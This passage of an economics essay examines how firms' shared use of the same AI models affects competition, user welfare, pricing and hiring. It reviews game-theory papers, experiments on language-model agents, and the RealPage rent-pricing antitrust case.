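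A platform whose rival uses Model 3 earns 0.42 by also choosing Model 3, 0.40 by choosing Model 2 and nothing by choosing Model 1. Model 3 is also the best choice when the rival uses Model 1 or Model 2, so both platforms adopt it and neither offers Model 2, although it is still in the pool. Writers gain 0.01, programmers lose 0.03, and the average falls from 0.85 to 0.84.

The best assignment would put one platform on Model 3 and the other on Model 2, for a user welfare of 0.855. This assignment is unstable because the platform on Model 2 would earn 0.40 and could gain 0.02 by switching, while its rival would lose 0.035. With a binding agreement, the platform on Model 3 could pay its rival 0.03 to stay on Model 2, and both would earn more than the 0.42 each would get after the switch. A company that owned both platforms would also choose the best assignment, since the combined payoff equals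 user welfare. That conclusion assumes there are no prices, because a real monopolist could charge more.

The new model makes users about 1% worse off, while the majority of writers in the earlier example left them about a fifth below the best possible welfare. The corresponding prices of anarchy are 1.02 and 1.26. As in hiring, the price of anarchy can never exceed 2. The same proof works because, if one platform alone switched to the model it has in the best assignment, it would win every group that it serves better with that model than any platform does in equilibrium.

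### Experiments with image and coding models

Wei and colleagues tested the game with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They fine-tuned it into five versions, one favouring aircraft and cars, one favouring ships and trucks, one favouring birds and cats, and two favouring cats and dogs. They simulated six groups of users, each with a list of preferred classes, and an image classifier scored 2,000 pictures from each model by how well they matched those preferences.

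Three platforms then chose from the five models for each of six mixes of users. In three mixes all the platforms chose the same model, in two they used two models, and in one they each chose a different model. In one of the first three mixes, two groups that liked vehicles made up 68% of users. All three platforms chose the aircraft-and-car model, which left the 20% who preferred birds, deer, frogs and horses with nothing suited to them.

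The researchers also added models to the pool one at a time. They report that clearly different models increased diversity, while a second strong cat-and-dog model reduced it. But they measured diversity with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the platforms' squared market shares, which measures market concentration and cannot show whether platforms use the same model. Three platforms with the same model each attract a third of users and score 0.333, which counts as maximum diversity on this index. In one mix where the platforms used two models, the index was 0.386, which counts as less diverse. The number of distinct models in use is better evidence of diversity.

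A new model can also help users considerably. When the researchers trained an entrant specifically to win users from the existing models, welfare rose from about 0.217 to 0.294, although the entrant's pictures were less varied. A cruder method, which changed only the mix of training pictures, slightly lowered welfare.

A further test used published benchmark scores for four open-weight models, mostly built for coding, and five simulated user groups. The paper reports that three platforms split between two models in two of three user mixes. This result doesn't follow from the scores it lists, which show Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as the best model for all five groups. All three platforms should therefore choose it, and no user would be worse off. In this game, convergence is harmless if the leading models differ mainly in overall ability, and can harm users only if the models are good at different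 things.

### Better data can have the same effect

In the examples so far, the pool of models changes. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) instead holds the number of competitors fixed and improves the data they all use. The firms build their own predictors, for instance by fine-tuning the same pretrained model, and users choose a firm that predicts correctly for them.

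Suppose 60% of users need the answer "yes" and 40% need "no", and three firms have no way to tell which users need which. The most accurate single predictor outputs "yes" for everyone and is wrong 40% of the time. But if all three firms used it, each would get a third of the market, and any one of them could get 40% by switching to "no". In equilibrium, two firms answer "yes" and one answers "no", so every user can find a firm with the right answer.

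Better data now let the firms divide users into two equally common types. In the first type, 60% need "no", and in the second, 80% need "yes". The best single predictor is now wrong only 30% of the time. The firms still offer both answers to the first type. For the second type, all three firms say "yes", because a firm that said "no" would win only 20% of those users instead of a third. The users of the second type who need "no", 10% of the whole market, can no longer get a correct answer from any firm.

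When answers are yes or no and m firms are equally well known, some firm serves the minority within a type only if that minority makes up more than 1/m of the type. Accurate data shrink minorities below that threshold, and adding competitors lowers the threshold.

Jagadeesan and colleagues found similar reversals when they simulated competition among three to eight firms on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with data supplied by five older image-recognition networks. When three firms sorted images into two classes, users did better with data from the VGG16 network than from AlexNet, even though a single firm could make substantially fewer errors with AlexNet's data. The best network for users changed with the number of firms, so a model's effect on users is hard to predict from its accuracy alone.

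Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, are more optimistic about competition. In their game, two firms choosing between two classifiers end up with different ones, unless the users for whom only one classifier is correct outnumber those for whom only the other is correct by more than two to one. In simulations on three datasets, where every firm started with the most accurate classifier, competition increased the share of users with at least one correct firm by 17% to 64%. But better data could hurt. When two firms had only two features of each user, every user could find a correct prediction, compared with 84% when the firms had all the features.

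### Users' judgement, prices and switching costs

A correct firm in the market helps only users who can identify it. If one firm always answers "yes" and another always answers "no", one of them is always right, but together they provide no information. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that users learn by trying several firms, which is plausible for music recommendations but much less so for medical or legal advice. If only some users in their three-firm example can tell which firm is right and the rest choose at random, the firms' equilibrium choices stay the same. Better data then reduce total errors unless more than 57% of users can tell which firm is right.

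Imperfect judgement can also improve the outcome. Wei and colleagues consider users who are more likely to choose a better platform but sometimes choose a worse one. In the market with 60% writers, if 62% of writers and 99% of programmers choose the platform that is better for them when the platforms differ, offering Model 1 no longer attracts all the writers, because it is only slightly better for them. Both platforms switch to Model 2, and users' average score rises from 0.68 to 0.83. When the groups are equal in size, the same imprecision harms users because the platforms stop specialising in different groups. In that case, a platform will specialise in writers only if about 92% of them notice that it is better.

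Neither the platforms nor the users pay for models in this game. Suppose instead that Models 1 and 3 each cost a platform 0.03 more than Model 2 to serve half the market, or about 7% of what it earns. After Model 3 is released, one platform adopts it and nets 0.425, while the other stays on Model 2 and earns 0.40. Neither gains by switching, and users get the best assignment, 0.855. A price difference can therefore keep the platforms on different models when equal prices would lead both to the same one.

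*Pricing and Competition for Generative AI* (Mahmood, 2024) assumes that users retry until they are satisfied, so they choose the model with the lowest price per attempt divided by its chance of success. Under this rule, a group of users may choose a model that performs worse for everyone if it is cheap enough. In the market where both platforms chose Model 2, writers would prefer Model 1 if it were more than 14% cheaper. The rule probably overstates the appeal of cheap models, since it ignores users' time and the harm from wrong answers they don't notice. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a quarter of the price of the leading closed models, so under the rule users would choose it for any task on which it was more than a quarter as likely to succeed as those models.

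Price competition also affects what platforms gain from a better model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models firms that build on one provider's model and finds that stronger price competition reduces the return on improving quality. Platforms with identical models would normally face such competition, which Wei and colleagues leave out. Price competition would make convergence less attractive to platforms and better for their customers.

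The effect of switching costs depends on which platform moves first. Suppose that when Model 3 appears, the platform on Model 1 can upgrade almost for free, perhaps because both models come from the same developer. Its rival on Model 2 would then gain only 0.02 by following, so a switching cost above that amount would keep it on Model 2, and users would receive 0.855. If the platform on Model 2 moves first instead, it takes the whole market because Model 3 beats Model 1 with both groups. The other platform must then move too, and if both available models cost the same to adopt, it chooses Model 3 and users receive 0.84.

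The game also allows each platform only one model, whereas firms such as Intercom use several. A platform that ran Models 2 and 3 and sent each user to the better one would earn about 0.63 against a rival with only Model 3. Both platforms would therefore run both models, and users would receive 0.855 from either platform. A platform that kept to one model while its rival used two would earn at most about 0.23, so each would pay up to 0.20 for the second model. If the second model cost 0.05 to run, both would pay for it, and each would net about 0.38, less than the 0.42 it earned when both used only Model 3.

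## Contests in which identical answers lose

In the previous game, a platform gains by differing from its rival only if some group of users prefers another model. In other markets a firm has a more direct reason to differ, because its product loses value when a rival offers the same one. An advertising agency, for example, gains little by pitching a slogan that a competitor has just pitched. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models such markets on the word game Scattergories. Players receive a letter and a category, such as S and fish, and each gives one answer that fits both. An answer scores only if nobody else gave it, so "snapper" can be a better choice than "salmon".

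### The payoff rule

Each player uses an AI tool to draw one answer at random from a list of possible answers. If an answer has a value of d and C players give it, each of them receives

payoff = d ÷ C^γ

The exponent γ sets the penalty for duplicate answers. When γ is 0 there is no penalty, and when it is 1 the players who give the same answer split its value equally. An infinite γ matches the scoring in Scattergories, where duplicates earn nothing.

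Players can make the tool's answers more varied, for instance by raising the temperature, which controls how random its output is. But they cannot make it give a lower-ranked answer more often than a higher-ranked one. Raghavan looks for an equilibrium in which all players use the same probabilities. If the tool ranks the answers correctly, every answer that players sometimes give must have the same expected payoff, or they would give the one with the higher payoff more often.

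Suppose two players use the same model, which has two possible answers worth 3 points and 2 points, and only a unique answer scores. If both players always use the model's top answer, both score nothing. If each instead gives the 3-point answer with probability p, that answer scores only when the rival gives the other one:

expected payoff from the 3-point answer = 3(1 − p)

expected payoff from the 2-point answer = 2p

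The two are equal when p is 0.6, and each player then expects 1.2 points. The players still give the same answer 52% of the time. If they always gave different answers, they would earn 5 points in total instead of an expected 2.4, but they would have to agree on who takes the better answer, and the other player would have to override the model's ranking.

### More competitors, more variety

The table shows how often each player gives the 3-point answer in equilibrium, as the number of players grows.

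| Players | Duplicates split the value | Only unique answers score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 68% | 55% |
| Very many | 60% | 50% |

Raghavan proves that both patterns hold in general: answers become more varied as players join and as the penalty for duplication increases. But they are never more varied than at the social optimum, which is the set of probabilities that would maximise welfare if every player used it. For the two rules in the table, welfare is the total value of the answers produced, counting each distinct answer once.

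When duplicates split the value, an externality keeps players too close to the popular answer. A player who duplicates the 3-point answer receives 1.5 points, all taken from the rival, and adds nothing to the range of answers. When duplicates earn nothing, a player's payoff equals the value that its answer adds, so the right-hand column is also the social optimum. With two players, the answers are worth 3.6 on average when duplicates split the value and 3.8 at the optimum. Raghavan proves that the price of anarchy is at most 2, as in the hiring and platform games.

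This definition of welfare assumes that firms with the same product compete on price, so customers gain what the firms lose. If only the players' own points count, the best probability in the two-player Scattergories example is 50%, which raises their combined score from 2.4 to 2.5.

### Why the best model alone can lose

Suppose Model A has only one valid answer, which is always valid, while Model B has ten different answers, each valid 70% of the time. Model A gets the better benchmark result, and a player with no competitors should use it. But if five players compete and a valid answer earns a point only when no one else gives it, one player uses Model A and the other four use Model B. Those four score about 0.51 each, and any of them who switched to Model A would score nothing.

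Raghavan found a similar reversal in 2024 experiments with six small open-weight models and 25 pairs of letters and categories. A seventh model judged whether answers were valid. Raghavan drew 2,000 answers from each model for each pair at each temperature and used them to simulate games with up to 15 players. In most simulations, players who gave the same answer split its value. A lone player got a valid answer 92% of the time with Llama 3.1 and 68% with Phi-3.5. With more players, Phi-3.5 did better because it gave many more distinct valid answers at higher temperatures. When players could choose between the two models, a clear majority chose Phi-3.5 in the larger games.

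Llama 3.2 scored below Llama 3.1 at every level of competition, but in large enough games some players still did best by choosing Llama 3.2.

Much stronger models have since replaced all six, and Raghavan warns against drawing general conclusions about them. A larger limitation is that Raghavan calculated which model and temperature would do best, whereas a real firm would have to discover this from its own sales. In the 2025 revision of the paper, Raghavan concludes that homogenization is "unlikely to persist in competitive markets". For that to hold, firms must notice what duplication costs them and have a sufficiently different model available. It is doubtful that foundation models differ enough, given how often Kim, Garg and colleagues found different ones making the same mistake.

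### Whether models diverge when it pays

An AI agent that makes choices for a firm may have to avoid duplicating its rivals' choices. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this with 16 language models and 301 people. Participants named something in each of 12 categories, such as a city, a colour or a month. Some earned a reward for matching a partner's answer, some earned one for giving a different answer, and the rest had no reason to do either. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

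| | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models responded to the incentive, since agreement between copies fell by more than half when differing was rewarded. But copies still matched 27% of the time, which is a poor result because two players picking letters of the alphabet at random would match only about 4% of the time.

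Comparing two people with two copies of a model is somewhat unfair, because two copies are more like one person answering twice. Two different models come much closer to the human result. A firm that wants its agent to act differently from a rival's may therefore gain more from using another model than from telling the agent to be different.

The models' written reasoning usually contained the right strategy, which was to look for an obscure answer, but copies that reason alike can arrive at the same one. When Ballestero and colleagues told models to list up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12%, from 26% for the same models in the main experiment. So the models could produce enough valid answers to have done better. Raising the temperature also helped, but it led to more failures when the task was to match. Telling a model that it faced an identical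 copy reduced agreement by only two percentage points.

Averages hide large differences between models. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time when differing was rewarded, while copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time, about as often as with no incentive to differ. The answers date from November 2025, so newer models may do better.

### Why identical agents stay together

Even agents that choose perfectly at random often collide by picking the same option. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that two agents drawing independently from the same probabilities over two options choose different ones at most half the time. Larger groups do worse if the number of options grows only as fast as the number of agents. In *Position* (2026), a paper on teams of learning agents, the chance of a collision approaches 63% as the group grows.

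*The Symmetry Trap*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, shows that agents that share the same parameters may not learn from experience to act differently either. These agents learn by gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the payoff. One test case is Hawk-Dove, a game in which two agents each choose whether to fight for a prize or yield. The payoffs below are invented, and Agent 1's is listed first.

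| | Agent 2 fights | Agent 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 fights** | −1, −1 | 4, 0 |
| **Agent 1 yields** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

Fighting has a higher expected payoff than yielding only if the other agent fights less than two-thirds of the time. Two agents that start alike and respond to the same expected payoffs will change their behavior in the same way until both fight two-thirds of the time. Their combined payoff is then about 1.3, compared with 4 if one fought and the other yielded.

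Now suppose one agent starts by fighting 70% of the time and the other 63%. The less aggressive agent faces an opponent that fights more than two-thirds of the time, so it learns to yield more. Its opponent learns to fight more, and eventually one always fights and the other always yields. In this simple version, any initial difference is enough to produce this split. Karuturi and colleagues derive a threshold below which differences in the agents' architecture do not lead them to different choices.

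They call their measure of the lost welfare the Price of Monoculture. They tested learning agents, language models playing repeated Hawk-Dove, and firms in Cournot competition, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. They report significant losses in all three, with sharp changes at the predicted thresholds. The theorem concerns agents that keep learning by adjusting their parameters. A deployer that rents a model can change its instructions but usually cannot retrain it after every contest.

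Agents can avoid collisions if each has a role and a rule for dividing the work. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a model collect coloured balls without communicating, and a ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. At a temperature of zero the copies never completed the task, even when one was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower", because the labels did not specify which balls belonged to whom. The researchers then instructed each agent to work out a division of labour from its role and the scene in front of it. Across all versions of the test, including some with targets that both agents had to choose, agents given this instruction succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other's choices.

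Those agents belonged to one team. Competing firms have nobody to assign them roles, and agreeing among themselves on who serves which customers would usually break competition law.

### How a freight market spreads demand

Prices and capacity limits can lead firms to make different choices without any agreement between them. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a market in which 50 AI agents, each buying transport for one company, chose among 20 trucking firms every day for 30 days. Each agent ranked three trucking firms, and its load went to the highest-ranked one with space. Trucking firms raised their prices when demand exceeded their capacity.

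In the standard version, every agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini. On the first day, the three most popular trucking firms received 79% of first choices on average. By the end of the month, the top three received about 42%, still well above the 18% that random choice would give. In one run, the initial favourite's share fell from 74% to about 12% as its price rose to the maximum allowed. When the researchers slowed the price changes, the favourite lost its lead more gradually but ended with a similar share. Capacity limits therefore accounted for most of the spread in demand.

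This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight and halved the buyers' surplus (the value of transport minus its price, allowing for the cost of unserved loads).

Dividing the buyers among GPT, Claude and Gemini models had no clearly detectable effect, because all three favoured the same trucking firm at the start. With only five runs, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Showing each trucking firm's remaining capacity worked much better. It cut the final share of the top three to 29%, from 46% across ten runs without it, and doubled the buyers' surplus. Total surplus also rose because the trucking firms carried more loads, so the buyers' gain did not come at the firms' expense. An agent choosing later in the day could see that the favourite was nearly full, so even identical agents acted on different information.

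Ezaki and colleagues treat the crowding on the first day as an upper bound, because all 50 agents had nearly the same instructions. Real companies would differ in their contracts, software and requirements. The simulation also left out any harm from choosing an unreliable trucking firm, since reliability affected reviews but not deliveries.

### When competition is enough

Competition alone can correct convergence when duplication hurts firms in a way they notice quickly and can act on. The freight buyers knew to look elsewhere when a truck was full or the price rose. Similarly, a publisher that releases AI-written stories every week could see sales fall and try a different model or more varied instructions.

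Two advertising agencies have no such opportunity if they use the same model and each pitch only once for the same contract. They may not discover that their ideas were identical until both have lost. Employers can have a similar problem if they use the same model and it leads them all to pursue the same applicants.

Switching models helps only if the new model makes different choices, and the freight experiment suggests that even models from different companies may not. A firm may have to create the difference itself, by giving the model information that rivals lack or by drawing at random from a long list of acceptable answers. Random choice is cheap, but it can lower quality if the less common answers are worse. A firm will accept lower quality only if duplication costs it more, which is unlikely in customer service.

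## Competing sellers that share a pricing algorithm

Competing sellers can profit from sharing a pricing model because it weakens competition between them. If both quote the same high price, the customer has no cheaper offer to accept and pays more. Similar output can hurt firms in other settings, such as when two advertising agencies pitch the same slogan and both lose the contract.

*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) studies sellers that charge customers different prices for the same thing, as Uber and Lyft do when they send discounts to only some riders. Each seller uses an algorithm to predict who would pay full price and offers everyone else a discount.

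### How a shared mistake raises prices

Suppose high-value customers will pay up to $30 and low-value customers up to $10. Two sellers each charge $30 to customers they think are high-value and $10 to the rest, and each seller misjudges 20% of each group. This hypothetical example assumes the pricing rule without showing that it is an equilibrium, so either seller might gain by pricing differently.

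| | Independent predictions | One shared prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A high-value customer faces two high prices | 64% | 80% |
| A low-value customer faces two high prices | 4% | 20% |

With independent predictions, a high-value customer gets at least one $10 offer 36% of the time, because one seller's mistake is enough. With a shared prediction, that falls to 20%, and the average of the lower quote rises from $22.80 to $26. Low-value customers suffer more, because the shared prediction prices one in five of them out of the market.

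Each seller still quotes $30 to 80% of high-value customers, exactly as before. An investigator who examined one seller's prices would find no change.

### When sellers prefer to make the same mistakes

Jo and colleagues let the correlation between the sellers' errors, ρ, vary from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If each prediction is right with probability a, the chance that a high-value customer faces two high prices is

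a² + ρa(1 − a)

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 gives 72%. The paper considers only cases in which following the predictions is an equilibrium for both sellers. In those cases, consumer welfare always falls as ρ rises if accuracy is imperfect and stays the same. Customers do best when the two quotes differ, which happens less often as correlation rises.

The effect on the sellers can go either way. Raising the correlation replaces split quotes with matching ones, half of them both high and half both low. Let H and L be the profit on a sale at the high and low price, and θ the share of customers who are high-value. When the quotes differ, a high-value customer still buys at the high price with probability σ, perhaps because comparing offers takes effort. The sellers gain from correlation if

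θ(1 − 2σ)(H − L) > (1 − θ)L

The left side is what the sellers gain from high-value customers when they stop undercutting each other. The right side is what they lose when both overprice a low-value customer whom one of them would otherwise have served. With 75% high-value customers, profits of $30 and $10, and σ at 0.1, the left side is 12 and the right side is 2.5. In that market, the sellers prefer correlation unless σ is above about 0.42. A σ of 0.5 would mean that customers ignore price differences altogether. Sellers therefore gain most from sharing a model when customers are most sensitive to price.

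### Giving up accuracy

Sellers may even prefer a worse model if they can share it. Suppose each seller in the same market can either build a model from its own data that is right 70% of the time, or buy data from a common vendor and get a model that is right only 60% of the time. If both buy, their predictions are identical. The table applies the paper's payoffs to these hypothetical numbers and shows each seller's profit per 1,000 customers in the market, with Seller 1's first.

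| | Seller 2 uses its own data | Seller 2 buys shared data |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 uses its own data** | $8,878, $8,878 | $8,245, $8,445 |
| **Seller 1 buys shared data** | $8,445, $8,245 | $9,000, $9,000 |

There are two equilibria, and both sellers earn more in the one with the worse model, $245 more in total. In that equilibrium, high-value customers pay $1,020 more, and about 78 of the 250 low-value customers who would otherwise have bought don't buy. Both the lower accuracy and the correlation contribute to this harm.

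Jo and colleagues prove that whenever sellers would prefer correlated models to independent ones of equal accuracy, there are cases where they would also prefer less accurate correlated models. They report that in this market, sellers would rather share a model that is right 60% of the time than have independent models that are right 72% of the time. By their payoff formulas, the break-even point is slightly lower, at about 71%.

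Sellers would have difficulty reaching the more profitable equilibrium without an agreement. The first to switch would lose $433 per 1,000 customers until its rival followed, and would then gain only $122. The analysis also leaves out the possibility that two sellers with the 60% model could ignore it and always charge $30. Each would earn $11,250, and neither could gain by changing its price alone, so using the shared predictions is not necessarily the most profitable way to avoid competing.

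### A test with census data

Jo and colleagues tested the idea on 2018 US Census records. Two simulated firms predicted whether people in California earned more than $50,000, with income standing in for willingness to pay. Each firm trained a model on its own random sample of 68,482 people and was tested on the same 58,700 others. The model could be a random forest, which combines many decision trees, or logistic regression, a simpler method. Random forests were more accurate, but two logistic regressions made the same prediction more often.

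It was an equilibrium for both firms to use random forests at all moderate ratios of high to low profit. When the high price was much more profitable and customers were price-sensitive, it was also an equilibrium for both to use logistic regression, and the firms earned more that way than with random forests.

In a second experiment, one firm had data from Texas and the other from Florida. Each could replace some or all of its data with shared Californian data in which the researchers had corrupted a quarter of the labels. With σ at 0.1 and a high-price profit six times the low-price profit, the firms took 90% and 70% of their data from the corrupted source in the only equilibrium. When the high-price profit was ten times the low-price profit, both firms used only the corrupted data in equilibrium.

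Those ratios compare profits, not prices, so they are less extreme than they sound. A seller with costs of $90 makes $10 at a price of $100 and $60 at a price of $150, which is a ratio of six. But the experiments contain no real prices or purchases, and the researchers chose settings that made the random forest the better model. The experiments show that ordinary training choices can produce the effect, but not how often firms make those choices.

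### What RealPage's software shared

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the allegations, which concern both data and recommendations.

Landlords gave RealPage confidential records of rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. Two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, used these records to recommend rents to competing landlords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, a manager of more than 240,000 apartments, the company sent RealPage its data daily, and its rivals' data influenced the rents the software recommended to it.

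The government also alleged that the software pushed rents up by design. It would not recommend a rent below a floor that depended on competitors' rents, but it could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling. Landlords also discussed pricing strategies at meetings that RealPage hosted.

The government argued that this broke Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade, in two ways. It alleged that landlords had agreed to share sensitive information, and that each had agreed with RealPage to use software they knew was likely to align their rents with those of competitors. The government separately accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

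### How the cases ended

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge had approved it by 19 May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) records that the parties agreed to it without a trial or a ruling on any issue of fact or law.

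The judgment generally bars the software from using competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and each landlord must set its own limit. An outside monitor will check compliance for at least three years.

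Tenants had brought their own cases, which a federal court in Tennessee combined. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court has approved settlements with RealPage and the landlords worth nearly $360 million. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and that court did not decide who was right either.

RealPage argued that its federal settlement had made the states' claims moot, but a court refused to dismiss them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). RealPage has also won a preliminary injunction against a New York law on rent-setting software. Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction* reports that the state has asked the court to reconsider.

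### The effect on rents

According to The Real Deal (2025), RealPage maintains that its data pushed rents down. The company also says its software helps landlords make independent decisions. Landlords could reject the software's recommendations, although the states allege that RealPage used several methods to get landlords to accept them automatically.

Since the settlements include no finding on rents, the best evidence comes from economists. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2024) studied American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. Buildings that used pricing software raised rents faster in booms and cut them more in busts, which gives RealPage's defence some support. But the pattern of rents fitted coordination better than independent pricing, and Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination raised rents by about $25 per apartment per month. In December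 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the increase at $70 a month. Both estimates depend on a model of what landlords would have charged if they had set prices independently, which nobody can observe.

### Sharing a model without sharing data

Rival sellers that use the same foundation model share much less than RealPage's customers allegedly did.

| | RealPage, as alleged | RealPage, under the judgment | Rivals using one foundation model |
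|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' current confidential data affect the price | yes | no, with narrow exceptions | no, unless someone pools the data |
| Training uses rivals' older confidential data | yes | yes, within limits | not normally |
| One model advises competing sellers | yes | yes | yes |
| Built-in rules favour increases | yes | no | no, unless sellers add them |

The effect that Jo and colleagues describe requires only that sellers use the same model. If two shops ask the same foundation model whether a customer would pay full price, and give it similar information, it may misjudge the same customers for both. Using different models would reduce the overlap but probably not eliminate it, since different models often make the same mistakes. Sellers would reduce it further by adding their own sales records. A foundation model that only drafts a seller's emails does not have this effect,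 because it does not influence the price.

Critics of the RealPage settlement object that it leaves the common model in place. One of them told Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data "is still price fixing". The objection is fair about the model's errors, since removing confidential data doesn't make the remaining ones independent.

But one term of the judgment addresses correlation directly. When a building has too little history of its own, RealPage can fill the gap with data from elsewhere or with an artificial demand curve, which need not contain any confidential information. The judgment prevents competing owners from using the same substitute because, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, a common substitute would be a way to align prices. A similar rule for foundation models would be harder to write, because sellers share the whole model and use it for many other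 things.

### Correlation without agreement

American law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, whatever the effect of the agreement. It generally permits parallel conduct, such as two firms independently raising prices when costs rise. Jo and colleagues conclude that firms are unlikely to break the law if they choose the same pricing model because it is the best one, without intending to match each other, even if their customers pay more.

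Courts can infer an agreement from parallel conduct if there is further evidence, known as "plus factors". One is that a firm acted against its own interests in a way that would make sense only if its rivals did the same. Jo and colleagues suggest that choosing a less accurate model to match a competitor could count, and that publicly announcing such a choice could amount to an invitation to collude. They also propose that the law should treat deliberately adopting correlated algorithms the same way as deliberate price coordination.

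The test works for the constructed market with two equilibria, where the first seller to switch takes a loss. It would fail in the census experiment where heavy use of the corrupted data was the only equilibrium, because each firm was making its best choice given its rival's. It would also rarely catch firms that converge on a leading foundation model, since quality and price usually give each firm enough reason to choose it. Proof of intent would have to come from other evidence, such as internal messages about what rivals use.

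The Justice Department's claim about alignment could be another way to establish liability, because it rests on each landlord's agreement with the software company and doesn't require direct contact between landlords. RealPage designed its product to set rents, and the government alleged that landlords understood the likely effect on competition. An ordinary contract for access to a general-purpose model would be much weaker evidence, since it need not mention prices. The claim also remains largely untested because of the settlements.

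Regulators could more easily prohibit explicit agreements to use the same model than independent decisions to do so. Willow Bridge's proposed settlement would bar it from agreeing with a competing property manager to use a particular pricing product, but such a ban would not affect rivals that choose the same model independently. Rules that make it easier to change supplier, such as the EU Data Act, would not affect them either if neither seller wants to switch.

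## A whole job market screened by one model

Employers that share a screening model mostly harm themselves, whereas sellers that share a pricing model can profit at their customers' expense. Some applicants also lose, and others gain. In the worked examples, two employers that shared an algorithm lost a few per cent at most. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), Peng and Garg extended the analysis to many employers and to applicants who choose between offers, and found that the loss can be larger.

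### One hiring bar for the whole market

In Peng and Garg's model, each applicant has a true value that is the same for every employer. Employers see only an estimate, which is the true value plus a random error. Under monoculture, all employers see the same estimate of an applicant, while under polyculture each employer's estimate has its own independent error. Applicants' preferences among employers vary at random, and there are fewer jobs than applicants. The outcome is a stable matching, meaning that no employer and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have.

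Because the employers are alike, they all end up with the same cutoff, P, the lowest estimate they will accept. Applicants get an offer from every employer whose estimate of them is above P, and they take the offer they like best. With m employers, an applicant of true value v therefore gets a job if

v + X > P(mono), with one shared model

v + the largest of X₁, …, Xₘ > P(poly), with independent evaluators

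where each X is an error. Independent evaluators give an applicant m chances of a high estimate. At the old cutoff too many people would qualify, so the cutoff rises until the number of hires equals the number of jobs. The same number of people get jobs under both systems.

In Peng and Garg's illustrations, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and there are jobs for half the applicants. The table applies their formulas to this market.

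| How employers evaluate applicants | Average true value of the people they hire |
|---|---|
| One shared model, any number of employers | 0.667 |
| 2 independent evaluators | 0.696 |
| 5 independent evaluators | 0.730 |
| 25 independent evaluators | 0.749 |
| Perfect information | 0.750 |

Twenty-five employers who exchange no information hire almost exactly the right people, even though each employer's estimates are as poor as ever. With 25 estimates per applicant, at least one overestimates nearly every applicant by close to the maximum error of 0.5. An applicant's highest estimate is therefore close to their true value plus a constant, so ranking applicants by their highest estimates puts them in nearly the right order. A shared model would need errors about an eighth as large as each independent employer's to do as well.

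Peng and Garg prove that, as the number of employers grows, independent evaluation selects only the best applicants if large errors are rare enough. Specifically, the error distribution must have a lighter tail than an exponential distribution. Gaussian errors meet this condition, but selection improves more slowly with them than with evenly spread errors.

The proof requires fully independent errors, which employers are unlikely to get from different foundation models. It also compares two systems without letting employers choose between them. Hedden and Raghavan argue that the loss is limited when employers can choose.

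### When a few errors are enormous

The result reverses if errors have a long tail, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common. Peng and Garg (2024) prove in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* that independent evaluators in a large market then choose people uniformly at random.

Suppose each of 50 employers has its own evaluator, which is accurate except that it mistakenly adds a huge bonus of random size to the score of one applicant in 50. Someone who applies to all 50 has a 64% chance of getting at least one bonus. If there are jobs for half of the applicants, they all go to people with bonuses, purely by luck. If the employers share one such evaluator, only 2% of applicants get a bonus, and nearly all the jobs are filled on merit. Before paying for different evaluators, employers would need to know how large their evaluators' errors can be as well as how often they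 occur.

### Which applicants gain

A shared model changes which applicants get jobs and which employers they join. The next table shows the market with 25 employers and evenly spread errors.

| Applicant's true value | Gets a job, shared model | Gets a job, independent evaluators | Gets first-choice employer, independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | almost 100% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 14% |
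| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 0% |

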